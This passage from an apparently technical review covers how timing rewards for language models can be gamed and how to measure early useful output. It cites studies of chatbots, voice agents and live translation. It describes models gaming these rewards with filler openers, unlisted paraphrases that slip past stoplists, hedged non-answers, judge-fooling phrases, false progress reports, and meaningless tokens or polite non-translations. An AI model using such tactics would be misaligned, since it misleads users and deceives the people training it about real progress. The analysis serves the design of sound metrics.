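The guess in the last row is wrong, because plan A is £12 cheaper. It is also the only move in the table that can mislead the user about the answer.

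Some of these habits appear in models that nobody rewarded for them. In three of the worked examples that Xie and colleagues print, the first visible passage copies part of the question. When asked for the gradient of a formula, the model first shows the formula from the question. In another example, it gives the answer −128, writes a few hidden words, and then shows −128 again. That repetition would lower the average inter-update wait without adding information. Xie and colleagues did not train on that measure, and they presented these examples mainly to show successful reasoning. But if a model already writes this way sometimes, a timing reward could reinforce the habit.

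### Timing the first useful text

The obvious remedy is to stop the clock at the first useful text instead of the first text of any kind. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, do this for a humanoid robot that answers customers' questions in car showrooms. When the main model is likely to be slow, a small second model writes a brief acknowledgement. They record the time $t_f$ at which this filler appears and the time $t_i$ of the first informative token, and then combine them with an adjustable weight:

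$$PL_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,t_i + \alpha \min(t_f, t_i)$$

$PL_\alpha$ is the wait the user is assumed to perceive. If $\alpha$ is 0, filler gets no credit, and if $\alpha$ is 1, the wait ends as soon as filler appears.

The choice of $\alpha$ can reverse a comparison. The next table gives the 95th-percentile wait, in seconds, when the system handled one request at a time.

| System | No credit for filler | Half credit | Full credit |
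|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers, no filler | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| PACE with fixed settings | 0.875 | 0.760 | 0.630 |
| PACE with adaptive settings | 0.795 | 0.688 | 0.642 |

Both versions of PACE are slower than the system without filler if filler gets no credit, and faster if it gets full credit. At four or more simultaneous requests, the amount of credit made no difference because filler was too rare to affect these figures. Huang and colleagues use the time to the first informative token as their main measure because they have no data of their own on how much filler shortens the perceived wait.

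Their system can easily separate filler from content because a different model writes each, but it does not check the meaning of the text. If the main model began with "Great question", the system would count that phrase as the first informative text. When one model writes everything, a measure has to examine the text to tell filler from content.

Wei and colleagues propose a measure that stops the clock at the start of the first visible passage with task-relevant content, such as a possible answer. Generic acknowledgements on a short stoplist do not count. They also recommend tracking the filler rate separately. However, their main results use the three position measures, which count any visible text regardless of its content.

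If the check for content works, it reverses the incentive to add filler. A 10-token greeting before 500 tokens of reasoning moves the first useful text from position 501 to 511, so for any positive $\lambda$ the greeting lowers the score by $10\lambda$ instead of raising it by $500\lambda$. A partial answer at position 301 scores higher than either the greeting or silence during the reasoning.

Guessing then becomes the main risk, because the model can no longer use filler as a safer way to be early. With the same accuracies as before, a guess at position 1 scores higher than a partial answer at position 301 when $\lambda$ is above about 0.0012. A developer who blocks filler therefore has to choose $\lambda$ carefully, even if its value hardly seemed to matter before.

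#### Getting past a stoplist

A stoplist can include "Good question" and "Let me look into that", but not every way of saying the same thing. A model might write "Comparing phone plans can be tricky" instead. It would produce such openers by chance, and training would then reinforce them. Suppose one response in a thousand opens with a pleasantry that is missing from the list. Wei and colleagues trained on 17,000 prompts with 16 responses to each. A single pass through that many prompts would produce about 272 such openers. If one of these were the only early text in an all-correct group of 16, GRPO would give that response an advantage of +3.87.

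If the stoplist used in the reward also defines the filler rate, that rate will not reveal a switch to unlisted filler. Suppose that before training, 40% of responses open with filler, all of it on the list. After training, none open with listed filler, but 90% open with unlisted filler. The measured filler rate has fallen from 40% to zero, while the real rate has more than doubled. People reading a random sample of openers would notice the change, and a classifier that was not used in the reward might also detect it.

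#### Naming an answer without giving one

A model can fool a rule that looks for a possible answer more easily than by guessing. It can write "It's either plan A or plan B," which names the right plan without committing to either. If the question offers a choice, restating it is enough. This brings back the original problem, because the model can be scored as answering at position 1 and keep its full accuracy.

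Xie and colleagues saw models learn something close to this. At first, they accepted an intermediate answer as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. Models trained on this rule quickly began to write very long intermediate answers that listed many possibilities, such as that a value might be 41, 42 or 43, so the researchers switched to requiring an exact match. The reward was for correctness, not speed, but a content-based clock that looks for answer words would have the same loophole. This is the most direct evidence that models can learn to exploit such a check during training.

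Requiring an exact match prevents this gaming only when someone already knows the right intermediate answers. Xie and colleagues could use it because their logic puzzles and multi-step questions came with these answers, which most chatbot requests lack.

Another check compares the early text with the final answer. Huang and colleagues count the share of turns in which the filler and the answer disagree on any fact. They found one conflict in 39 turns with filler when the system waited a fixed time for the filler, and none in nine turns with their adaptive version. Nine turns are too few to show that the adaptive version is safer. This check can catch a wrong guess that the model later corrects, but filler that states no facts always passes. A model could also avoid conflicts by sticking to a wrong guess, although it would then lose the reward for correctness.

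### Asking a judge model

A language model can judge whether each visible passage helps. Unlike a word list, it can detect paraphrases and passages that only repeat the question.

Liang, Berant and colleagues (2025), in *PLANTAIN*, used judges in this way for models that show the user a plan before they do most of their reasoning. Their timing measure counts the hidden tokens before the first visible response, and across four tests it fell from an average of 1,419 to 516 for the smaller of two models. Because that number says nothing about the quality of the plan, they had a judge label each visible passage helpful or not helpful. They also put a judge's score into the reward for training on coding problems:

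$$r = r_{\text{format}} \times \left(1 + r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{helpful}} + r_{\text{tests}}\right)$$

The format term is 1 if the response has all its required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. The second term in the brackets is the share of tests that the model's code passes, and the last is 1 if the model has written tests of its own. The helpfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the plan. No term rewards speed, so the model earns nothing extra for producing an empty opener early.

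But raising the judge's helpfulness score from 0 to 1 adds as much reward as going from code that fails every test to code that passes them all. If the judge gives higher scores to plans that are long, confident or neatly numbered, the model can learn to write such plans whether or not they help. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may reflect the biases of the model behind it.

Their timing measure also does not depend on the judge's decision. In one version of the system, a judge standing in for the user could reject the first plan and ask for another, and did so for about 22% of problems. The clock stopped at the first plan even when the judge rejected it. Stopping the clock at the first accepted plan would connect the speed measure to the quality measure.

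A judge can show that a large improvement in timing has brought little benefit. Xie and colleagues asked a judge to compare responses to 126 problems that all of their methods had solved. Without rewards for correct intermediate answers, interleaving cut TTFT by about 80% but won only 46.7% of the comparisons against a model that reasoned in full before answering. They concluded that not all of the early answers were useful. With rewards for correct intermediate answers, interleaving won 51.4%.

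The basic interleaved model won 63.4% of the time on problems like those used in training, but only 29.9% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The overall score gives both groups equal weight, even though 88 of the 126 problems were unfamiliar. Weighting by the number of problems would lower the model's overall win rate from 46.7% to roughly 40%.

The comparison also has two weaknesses as a test of timing. The judge's instructions identified which response used interleaving and described it as giving answers "as soon as they are derived", which may have influenced the scores. The judge also read finished responses, so it could rate only how timely the feedback looked, without having to wait for it.

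When a judge's verdict is used as a reward, a model can learn to earn it with output that has no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed into generic openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", because the judge accepted them as correct answers.

### Deleting the early text

A more direct test would be to delete the early text and see whether the reader loses anything. This is a proposal, not an established method, and its results would depend on how the test is done.

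The comparison has to stop the response right after the early passage. Deleting the passage from the finished response would give the wrong result. If a response gives plan A's cost as £348 early on and repeats the figure at the end, a reader of the finished response loses nothing when the first mention is deleted, even though that mention gave the user the figure sooner.

Suppose a reader answers a fixed set of questions about the task. Let $S_0$ be the reader's score after seeing only the user's request, and $S_k$ the score after also seeing the first $k$ visible passages. The value of passage $k$ is

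$$\Delta_k = S_k - S_{k-1}$$

For the phone plans, the questions could be what plan A costs, what plan B costs and which is cheaper. A reader who has no time for arithmetic cannot answer the first from the request alone. "Plan A comes to £348" lets the reader answer it, so it adds a third of the total score. "Good question" adds nothing, however the model phrases it. Restating the request also adds nothing, because the reader has already seen it.

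Splitting an update does not help either. The values of all the passages add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k = S_K - S_0$$

where $K$ is the number of passages. The total depends only on what the reader knows at the start and at the end, so cutting one update into five shares the credit out without creating any more. A timing score could then weight each $\Delta_k$ by how early the passage appears.

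Guesses can still earn credit. A reader with no information picks the cheaper of two plans half the time. If the model's first guess is right 60% of the time, showing it raises the reader's average score by 0.1, although the model has not worked anything out. This would change if the reader could decline to answer for zero points and lost two points for each wrong answer. A reader who trusted the guess would then average $0.6 - 2 \times 0.4 = -0.2$, which is worse than declining.

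Choosing the reader is a harder problem. People are slow and expensive, so a developer would probably use a language model. A strong model might work out the plans without the update, so even a useful update would appear worthless. If the test became part of the reward, training could also produce wording that improves that model's answers without helping a person. Changing the reader from time to time and checking some of the results with people would make that harder.

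The questions also limit what the test can detect. A plan can help the reader by showing that the model has misunderstood the request, but the reader's score will reflect this only if the questions include one about what the model is going to do. Each visible passage also needs its own reading. A response with ten passages takes eleven readings, so testing a sample of responses would take far fewer readings than testing every response in training.

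## When filler helps the user or the model

A test that measures only what the reader learns scores "Good question" at zero. A greeting could still be useful if it made the wait easier. Extra tokens can also help some models reach the right answer, even when the tokens are meaningless.

### What people make of fillers

The most detailed evidence on users comes from voice agents in virtual reality. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk freely with nine virtual characters, such as a hotel receptionist and a shop manager. A language model wrote the characters' replies, which began 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds after the person stopped speaking. During the wait, the character did nothing, showed a rotating icon with a processing sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something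 like "Hmm, let's see..."

The gestures and spoken phrases made characters seem quicker at delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds, but not at 1.5 seconds. Average ratings of engagement, competence and general impression were also slightly higher than with no filler, but not significantly. The icon and sound had no significant effect on any rating. The length of the delay affected perceived speed much more than the filler did, with effect sizes (partial eta squared) of 0.42 and 0.08. Even so, 35 of the 54 participants ranked the gestures and phrases first for future products, while 12 chose the icon and seven chose no filler.

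Participants rated their agreement that the agent "was quick to start responding meaningfully". Fillers raised agreement even though the meaningful reply started no sooner. Filler can therefore improve people's ratings of speed much as it can improve time to first token (TTFT), and a developer who trained on such ratings instead of a timer would still be rewarding filler. Filler probably distorts ratings of competence less, since it changed them less.

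In *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents*, Gonzales, Kalamkar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to interview virtual job candidates, who answered after two, four or eight seconds. Participants found the response time more appropriate when the candidate made thinking gestures, with an occasional "Hmm", than when a progress bar filled up. Two-thirds preferred the gestures, while 12.5% and 4.2% preferred the two progress bar designs. The researchers had expected progress bars to do better, because a bar shows how much of the wait is left.

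All of these characters had faces and bodies, and their gestures may account for much of the benefit. When Maslych and colleagues asked which part of the filler helped more, 16 people chose the gestures, 14 chose the spoken phrases and 24 saw no difference. These results may not apply to a written "Good question" in a chat window, which has no gesture or voice.

Fillers can also make people think less of a system. In a 2019 experiment by Jeong, Lee and Kang, people judged agents that used conversational fillers to be less intelligent. Maslych and colleagues cite this as a finding about robots and simple fillers, but Gonzales and colleagues describe the systems as voice agents. Gonzales and colleagues also cite work by Liu and others in which fillers in a sales conversation made customers suspicious of ulterior motives and less inclined to buy. Fillers that fit the context may do better. In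 a study by Boukaram and others, any filler made the response time more acceptable, and contextual fillers also made the system seem more competent.

ConvFill, the voice system in *Thinking-while-speaking*, uses two models to produce contextual fillers. A small one, the Talker, runs on a laptop and starts speaking almost immediately. A much larger one, the Reasoner, works out the answer and sends it in short pieces, which the Talker turns into conversation. Eighteen people compared ConvFill with a large model that answered directly. On a five-point scale, they rated ConvFill higher for speed (4.24 against 3.46), lower for naturalness (3.83 against 4.41) and about the same for satisfaction (3.81 against 3.80).

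Their preferences varied by task:

| Task | Reasoner's first output (seconds) | Talker's first sentence (seconds) | Ranked ConvFill first | Ranked the large model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 2.9 | 0.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Questions about a database | 4.9 | 1.0 | 12 | 5 |
| Questions about an email inbox | 7.2 | 0.5 | 11 | 7 |

The ConvFill paper found a clear preference only for the database task, even though the inbox task had the longest waits. It suggests that too much filler may be worse than silence, since the Talker produced more of it during long waits. But a difference of 12 people to 11 is far too small to establish this. The study also did not isolate the effect of filler, because ConvFill also delivers the answer differently from the large model.

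### Remarks drawn from the reasoning

In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to fill the silence with something more informative. Their main model reasons silently and emits a marker when it reaches a preliminary conclusion. A small second model then turns the reasoning so far into a one-sentence remark, which the system speaks while the main model keeps reasoning. The first remark comes before any reasoning and draws only on the question. A controller requests another remark if the user would otherwise hear silence. When the reasoning ends, the controller cancels any remarks the system has not started to speak.

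This cut the silence during reasoning on spoken mathematics problems from 12.82 seconds to 0.36. Accuracy on multi-step problems was 83.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model that reasoned in silence. However, the remarks also delayed the answer by an average of 4.34 seconds, because the system finishes the current remark before starting the final response.

Those figures assume 40 tokens a second, and faster hardware makes this trade worse. At 160 tokens a second, the user would wait only about 3.2 seconds for the same silent reasoning, but Ao and colleagues measured a 5.66-second delay from the remarks. A score based on silence would not show this delay, since the silence at that speed lasted 0.03 seconds.

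For 50 problems, Ao and colleagues asked three people to compare a spoken response that included remarks before the answer with one that had only silence until the answer. The listeners found the version with remarks more responsive in 99.3% of comparisons and preferred it overall in 85.3%. Because the only alternative was silence, these results do not show that the content of the remarks mattered. Generic filler such as "Hmm, let's see" might have done as well, and Ao and colleagues leave a controlled comparison to future work.

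One of their examples shows why that comparison matters. The question is how many fish disappeared from a pond that once held 7 goldfish and 12 catfish and now holds 15 fish. The reasoning finished while the first remark was still playing, so the controller cancelled the other remarks. The only remark the user heard was a restatement of the question, which is also one way to game a timing score.

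A remark can also accurately report reasoning that is wrong. In another example, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed, the rower covers 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The model says aloud that it has realised the shore is 64 feet away. The distance is actually 80 feet, so the boat takes on 16 litres, but the mistake would give 12.8. Ao and colleagues present this as a chance for the user to step in, although their system does not yet support interruptions. If nobody steps in, the remark may entrench the error, because the system adds each spoken remark to the main model's context so that the final response will agree with it.

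### How meaningless tokens can help a model

A language model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next one. Each extra token, even a meaningless one, gives the model another position at which to compute and store intermediate results that later tokens can use.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, demonstrated this with a very small model that they trained from scratch. One of their puzzles gives a list of digit pairs and asks whether any three of them satisfy

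$$x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod{10}$$

in both digits. For the list (0,5), (7,5), (2,2), (1,3) the answer is yes, because the last three add up to (10,10). With a row of dots between the puzzle and the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy. Without the dots its accuracy was low, even after five times as many training steps.

The model can divide the work among the dots. In one layer, it adds a different two of the pairs at each dot, and in the next it searches there for a third pair that completes the sum. At the answer position, it then checks whether a match was found at any dot. Because this work happens in parallel, the dots cannot replace a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Training a model to use the dots was also hard. Pfau and colleagues had to train on written solutions that broke the puzzle into independent sums, because ordinary step-by-step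 solutions did not work. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler on standard tests.

Some newer models benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and the place for its answer. The models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, had to answer without written reasoning. The table gives accuracy without and with filler.

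| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a number to it | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Find a letter in a name the model must recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. As the filler got longer, accuracy rose, levelled off and eventually fell. Filler placed before the question did not help. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

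To check whether the models were using the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal state at those positions from one question to another. With 100 dots, DeepSeek V3 then gave the answer to the question the state came from 13% of the time, so the state at the dots evidently held part of the calculation.

Visible filler still doesn't help the reader. The intermediate results are in the model's internal state, which researchers can examine but users cannot, so users see only dots. The gains also come from models that had no chance to reason in writing. A model that writes hundreds of hidden tokens before its answer already has those extra positions and can use them for steps that depend on one another. If a few more positions helped, the model could add them to its hidden reasoning, where they would not count as early output.

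The finding complicates the diagnosis of filler, because a reward for correct answers could encourage it even without a timing reward. Kimi K2.5 normally reasons before it answers, but Brauer and colleagues switched off this reasoning and told it to write filler instead. It did so in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, accuracy on the equations was 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 28.7% without filler. RL could reinforce a habit that improves accuracy this much. A developer who finds filler after training could give the model the same number of hidden tokens and remove the visible ones. If accuracy holds, there is no reason to show the filler to the user.

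### Acknowledgements, progress and pretence

For the phone-plan question, the table compares early messages that are honest but uninformative with ones that sound informative but aren't honest.

| Message | Example | When it is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "I'll compare the totals over two years." | At once, if the model goes on to do it |
| Progress report | "Plan A comes to £348." | Once the model has worked this out |
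| False progress | "I've checked plan A and I'm nearly done." | Not before the model has checked plan A |

An acknowledgement lets the user know that the request has arrived and, at best, how the model has understood it. This helps a little, especially when the user would otherwise face a long silence that looks like a crash. A progress report gives the user something to use or correct. A false progress report may be just as reassuring, but it can keep the user waiting for work that has not begun.

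User ratings are unlikely to reveal false progress. In the study by Maslych and colleagues, a reply was ready after about 1.5 seconds on average, and the software held it back to create the longer delays. A character that said "Hmm, let's see..." and touched its chin during a 6.5-second delay was mostly pretending to think, yet participants rated it as quicker than a silent one. Because the appearance of work improved the ratings, a reward based on them would encourage that appearance whether or not the model was doing any work.

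A better test compares each message with what the model had done by that point. For example, "I've checked plan A" is false if the hidden reasoning and tool calls before it contain no such check. This is easier than judging whether a message is helpful, because the evidence is already in the record.

Both voice projects had some difficulty applying a similar rule to their training data. ConvFill's developers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write example conversations and found that fillers often included information from later in the conversation. They therefore rejected examples automatically, for instance when a response contained a name that neither the user nor the Reasoner had yet mentioned. Ao and colleagues told the model that wrote their example remarks to use only the reasoning completed so far, but they also showed it the final response and told it not to contradict it. A model trained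 on remarks written with this hindsight could learn to sound surer than its reasoning justifies.

### Leaving acknowledgements to the interface or a second model

The main model does not have to write the acknowledgement. In two studies, the fillers that people preferred came from a script. In the study by Maslych and colleagues, the software picked each spoken phrase at random from a list of six and each gesture from a list of three. Gonzales and colleagues used nine animations and a "Hmm" at six pitches.

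An interface can confirm a request immediately, without using any of the model's tokens. It can also show accurate status information, such as which tool is running. Chat products already show pulsing dots or spinning icons, although the evidence that simple icons make a wait feel shorter is weak. Maslych and colleagues suggest using icons or no filler where accuracy matters more than speed or likeability. They worry that human-like cues in settings such as medicine could discourage people from checking the answer.

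A small second model can fit its words to the request, and it is cheap to train. Generating the data for ConvFill cost about $2,400, and the paper estimates that training all seven versions of the Talker cost $134. The drawback is that the Talker speaks before it has the answer. On a set of long, task-based dialogues, an automatic check found that about 19% of one version's fillers contradicted information from the Reasoner. The paper also warns that the Talker may not follow the Reasoner's safety constraints straight away. It could, for example, sound willing to help with a request the Reasoner is about to refuse.

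Even if something other than the main model writes the acknowledgement, the main model can still add its own. If the timing reward counts only the main model's text, a greeting is rewarded as much as before. If the interface's message stops the clock instead, every response gets the same timing score, so the main model gains nothing from opening with either a greeting or an early partial answer. Rewarding early partial answers but not greetings still requires a clock that stops only at useful text.

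## Live translation: speed rewards and what models did with them

Researchers have been training live translation systems to be quick for about ten years, much longer than they have chatbots. A live translator has to start before the speaker finishes, so its score has to cover delay as well as quality. *Learning to Translate in Real-time with Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used RL with a reward that added a delay term to a quality term. Researchers have since recorded several ways such rewards can fail. In one experiment, a speed reward led a model to write meaningless tokens.

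### Reading, writing and lag

At each step, a live translation system either reads more of the source or writes more of the translation. Waiting tends to improve quality, because later words can settle the meaning of earlier ones. *SeqPO-SiMT* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the English word "bark", which a system cannot translate safely until it reaches the word "tree".

*SIMULEVAL* (Ma, Dousti and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for testing live translation, defines the delay of a word as the amount of source the system had read when it wrote that word. It measures this in words for text and in seconds for speech, and leaves out computing time.

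The most widely used measure, Average Lagging, compares these delays with those of an ideal translator that starts immediately and spreads its words evenly over the speech:

$$\mathrm{AL} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{\tau}\left(d_i - (i-1)\frac{T}{N}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the delay of word $i$, $T$ is the length of the speech and $N$ is the number of words the ideal translator writes. The sum stops at word $\tau$, the first the system writes after reading the whole source.

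Suppose a speaker talks for six seconds and the reference translation used for comparison has six words. The ideal translator writes them at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds. A system that writes them at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6 seconds is two seconds behind on every word up to $\tau$, so its Average Lagging is 2.

### Stopping early and writing too much

The result depends heavily on the choice of $N$. The original version for text set $N$ to the number of words in the system's own output. Ma and colleagues noticed that for speech this favours systems that stop too early, for instance because they mistake a long pause for the end. Suppose a system writes three words, at 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds, and then stops. $N$ is then 3, so the ideal translator writes one word every two seconds, and the system's average lag is −0.5 seconds, as if it were ahead of the speaker.

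Ma and colleagues therefore set $N$ to the length of the reference. The same system now gets a lag of 0.5 seconds. That is still a very good lag score for half a translation, because only a quality score can penalize the system for words it never writes.

The correction also created the opposite problem. Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Generation Cannot Be Rewarded*, showed that a system could now lower its lag by writing more words than the reference contains. The formula compares each extra word with a later ideal time, so the lag shrinks and can become negative. They proposed Length-Adaptive Average Lagging, which uses the longer of the two lengths:

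$$N = \max\{|Y|, |Y^*|\}$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of words the system writes and $|Y^*|$ the number in the reference.

The next table shows both measures for the six-second example. In all three rows, the six translated words appear at the same times as before.

| Output | Average Lagging (seconds) | Length-adaptive version (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Six translated words | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The same, with an empty word after each | −0.22 | 1.78 |
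| The same, with six empty words at one second | −2.64 | −0.14 |

The length-adaptive version almost corrects the problem in the second row, but not the one in the third. It is calculated as if any extra length were spread throughout the output, so a burst of filler at the start still makes the system appear to keep up with the speaker.

Papi and colleagues addressed ordinary wordiness, not filler. In their main example, a system translated the start of a sentence as "En primer lugar" where the Spanish reference had "Primero". The two extra words shifted every later comparison, so the measured lag was 198 milliseconds. Matching the words correctly gave 846 milliseconds, and the length-adaptive formula gave 707. On a whole test set, the formula raised the same system's measured lag at its fastest setting from 735 to 1,018 milliseconds. At one setting, it also changed which of two other systems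 looked faster.

### Systems that start quickly and then wait

Polák, Papi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Late Than Never*, compared these measures with a more direct one. They used software to match each translated word with its source word, and calculated the average time between the speaker finishing the source word and the translation appearing. For each pair of systems, they checked whether the same one was faster by a lag measure as by the direct measure.

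On short clips, Average Lagging agreed with the direct measure for 64% of pairs, and the length-adaptive version agreed with it for 67%. Most of the disagreement came from systems that wrote a few words quickly, waited for the clip to end and then translated the rest. Without those systems, agreement rose to 96% and 99%.

To find such systems, Polák and colleagues compared the percentage of words a system should write before the clips end, given its lag, with the percentage it actually writes. A system that lags by one second on ten-second clips should write about 90% of its words before the clips end. If it writes far fewer, its early words are not typical of the rest. They flagged any system with a gap of more than 20 percentage points, which removed 54 of 167 sets of results. The largest gap was 81 points.

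They blame the test for this, because it signals when the clip ends and then allows a system to write the remaining words with no further delay. They do not suggest that anyone designed systems to behave this way.

Their own measure, YAAL, counts only words written before the clip ends, and it agreed with the direct measure for 98% of pairs. Some of that agreement arises because the direct measure leaves out the later words too. For the system with the 81-point gap, the lag was 0.9 seconds by the direct measure, 0.8 by YAAL and 4.9 by Average Lagging. Most of that system's translation arrived after the speaker had finished, so a listener might well find 4.9 more accurate. YAAL therefore needs to be used with the test for quick starts, as Polák and colleagues recommend.

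For long recordings, software also has to work out which part of the output translates which sentence. The length-adaptive measure agreed with the direct one for 82% of pairs with the field's usual tool, mwerSegmenter, and for 94% with a new tool by Polák and colleagues.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with sentences that match nothing. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) leaves them out of the lag score, so a separate sentence of filler gets no credit for being early and no penalty.

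### A speed reward that produced meaningless tokens

Xu and colleagues trained a language model with seven billion parameters to translate text between Chinese and English. The source arrives a few words at a time, and after each piece the model writes some translation or nothing. For each sentence, the model produces five complete translations. COMET, a separate model that rates translations, scores their quality, and Average Lagging scores their speed. Each score is normalised within the group, and the reward is

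$$r = \lambda q - L$$

where $q$ is the normalised quality, $L$ the normalised lag and $\lambda$ the weight of quality, which they set to 2. Here too, dividing by the spread magnifies tiny differences in lag.

They also put a floor under $L$, so that a translation earns nothing more for being faster than a certain point. (The paper sets the floor at the number of words in each piece of source but applies it to a score measured in standard deviations, so the exact cut-off is unclear.)

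When the researchers removed the floor, Average Lagging dropped sharply during training and became negative, while COMET kept falling. In the translations, they found that the model tended to write "numerous meaningless tokens", which they explain as an easy way to reduce the measured lag and so raise the reward.

This is the most direct evidence that a speed reward can teach a language model to write filler. When Xu and colleagues changed one part of the reward, the score and the output both changed as expected from the formula. The quality term did not prevent the filler. The evidence is still thin because it consists of a comparison of training curves and a general description of the output, with no token count.

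The result also depends on their choice to train on ordinary Average Lagging, three years after Papi and colleagues had shown that extra words lower it. The length-adaptive version would have made evenly spread padding much less effective, but the six-second example suggests that a model could still gain by putting its padding at the start.

With the floor in place, lag fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, while COMET improved and then levelled off. On English–Chinese news at the faster of two settings, the trained model scored 87.4 on COMET with a lag of 4.43 words, while the model before RL scored 85.5 with a lag of 5.02 words. The paper's headline result, a lag 6.17 words shorter, compares the trained model's faster setting with the earlier model's slower one.

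### Rewarding speed only for good translations

Ouyang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech*, instead use a gated reward, which counts a sentence's speed only if its translation reaches a minimum quality. They argue that latency is easier to optimise than quality, because a model can reduce it just by translating early, whether or not the translation is right.

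Their model translates English speech into Chinese, German or Japanese. They first trained it with SFT on artificial examples of live translation, and then used a version of GRPO with 16 attempts at each stretch of speech. Software splits each attempt into sentences and matches them with the reference. MetricX, a model trained to rate translations, gives each sentence a quality score $q$ from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. The latency score is

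$$l = \begin{cases} \mathrm{LAAL} & \text{if } q \ge -5 \\ 10 \text{ seconds} & \text{if } q < -5 \end{cases}$$

where LAAL is the length-adaptive lag. Ouyang and colleagues average both scores over all sentences, normalise them separately within the group and subtract half the latency score from the quality score. A sentence of output that matches nothing in the reference gets the worst score for both, −25 and 10 seconds, and so does a reference sentence that the model skips. A separate sentence of filler is therefore expensive.

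Suppose an attempt contains a good sentence with a quality of −2 and a lag of 1.5 seconds, and a poor one with a quality of −7 and a lag of 0.5 seconds. Without the gate, the poor sentence lowers the average lag to 1 second. With the gate, the poor sentence counts as 10 seconds, so the average is 5.75 seconds. If the model instead waits 2 seconds to write the second sentence, and this raises its quality to −5, the sentence passes the gate and the average falls to 1.75 seconds.

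Applying the gate to the whole passage would be weaker. The average quality here is −4.5, which passes, so the poor sentence would get full credit for its speed. Ouyang and colleagues tested both versions, along with two rewards that have no gate:

| Training | Lag (ms) | COMET | MetricX | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 1,216 | 0.735 | −4.52 | 44.5 |
| RL, normalised scores, no gate | 1,555 | 0.798 | −3.41 | 41.1 |
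| RL, with a floor on the lag score | 1,805 | 0.806 | −3.39 | 42.2 |
| RL, gate on the whole passage | 1,544 | 0.816 | −3.27 | 42.8 |
| RL, gate on each sentence | 1,383 | 0.823 | −3.21 | 43.4 |

Of the four RL versions, the sentence-level gate gave the best quality on every measure and the shortest lag. The floor, adapted from Xu and colleagues, gave the longest lag. It also made training unstable at its original setting and had to be reduced to a third of that.

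These results support using the gate, but they do not show that the model produces filler without it. The ungated model was slower than the SFT model and scored better on COMET and MetricX, the opposite of what over-optimising for speed would produce. The lag figures also include a 10-second penalty for each unmatched sentence, so a shorter lag may partly reflect fewer omissions.

The gate may improve quality because it adds a large reward for crossing the threshold. When a sentence's quality score rises from just below −5 to just above it, its latency score falls from 10 seconds to perhaps one or two. Quality fell when Ouyang and colleagues lowered the maximum from 10 seconds to 5, but raising it to 20 made little difference.

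Moving the threshold had the expected effects, averaged over five training runs. At −3, lag was much longer, probably because the model had more trouble reaching the required quality. If all 16 attempts at a sentence fail, they all get 10 seconds, so training on that sentence doesn't reward speed. At −7 or −9, lag was shorter but quality was lower. The chosen threshold, −5, is close to the SFT model's average of −4.52 in the table. A developer who copied this design would probably have to set the threshold by the starting model's ability, since a threshold that nearly every answer passes, or nearly every answer fails, has little effect.

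### Nonsense that passed the quality check

The gate also depends on the software that matches output to reference sentences. Ouyang and colleagues tried mwerSegmenter, which performed poorly in tests by Polák and colleagues. It always finds a match, even for gibberish, and the model trained with it learned to write polite replies instead of translations.

For the source sentence "There is a technique element too," the model wrote, in Chinese, "Yes, I understand. Thank you." This scored −0.53 on MetricX, which is almost perfect and far better than the successful model's average of −3.21 in the table. For a longer sentence about how a "Scrum Master" helps a product owner, the model wrote a string of phrases such as "No problem, I've got it" and scored −0.83.

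These replies came from a fault in the quality scoring, although they look like the acknowledgements a speed reward might produce. The matching tool paired the replies with real sentences, and MetricX then rated them highly. A reward for quality alone could have had the same weakness. Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether the speed term made the problem worse. It could have, because a model can write "Yes, I understand" without waiting to hear the sentence.

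A gate cannot stop this kind of failure. Both replies scored well above −5, so they qualified for the speed reward. The fix was to switch to SEGALE, a matching tool that can mark a sentence as unmatched and so give it the worst scores.

MetricX can give high scores to output in the wrong language. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested it without a reference translation, using only the source and the output. For one English sentence that a model was supposed to translate into Chinese, MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase. Liu and colleagues also found that RL can amplify such faults until a model simply repeats the source. Ouyang and colleagues' version of MetricX also used a reference, which should make some of these errors easier to catch. But all the scores that Liu and colleagues report for these faulty outputs would have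 passed a threshold of −5.

Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward. If the output is in the wrong language, it gets −25. Otherwise, it earns up to 20 extra points for how well its words match those of the source:
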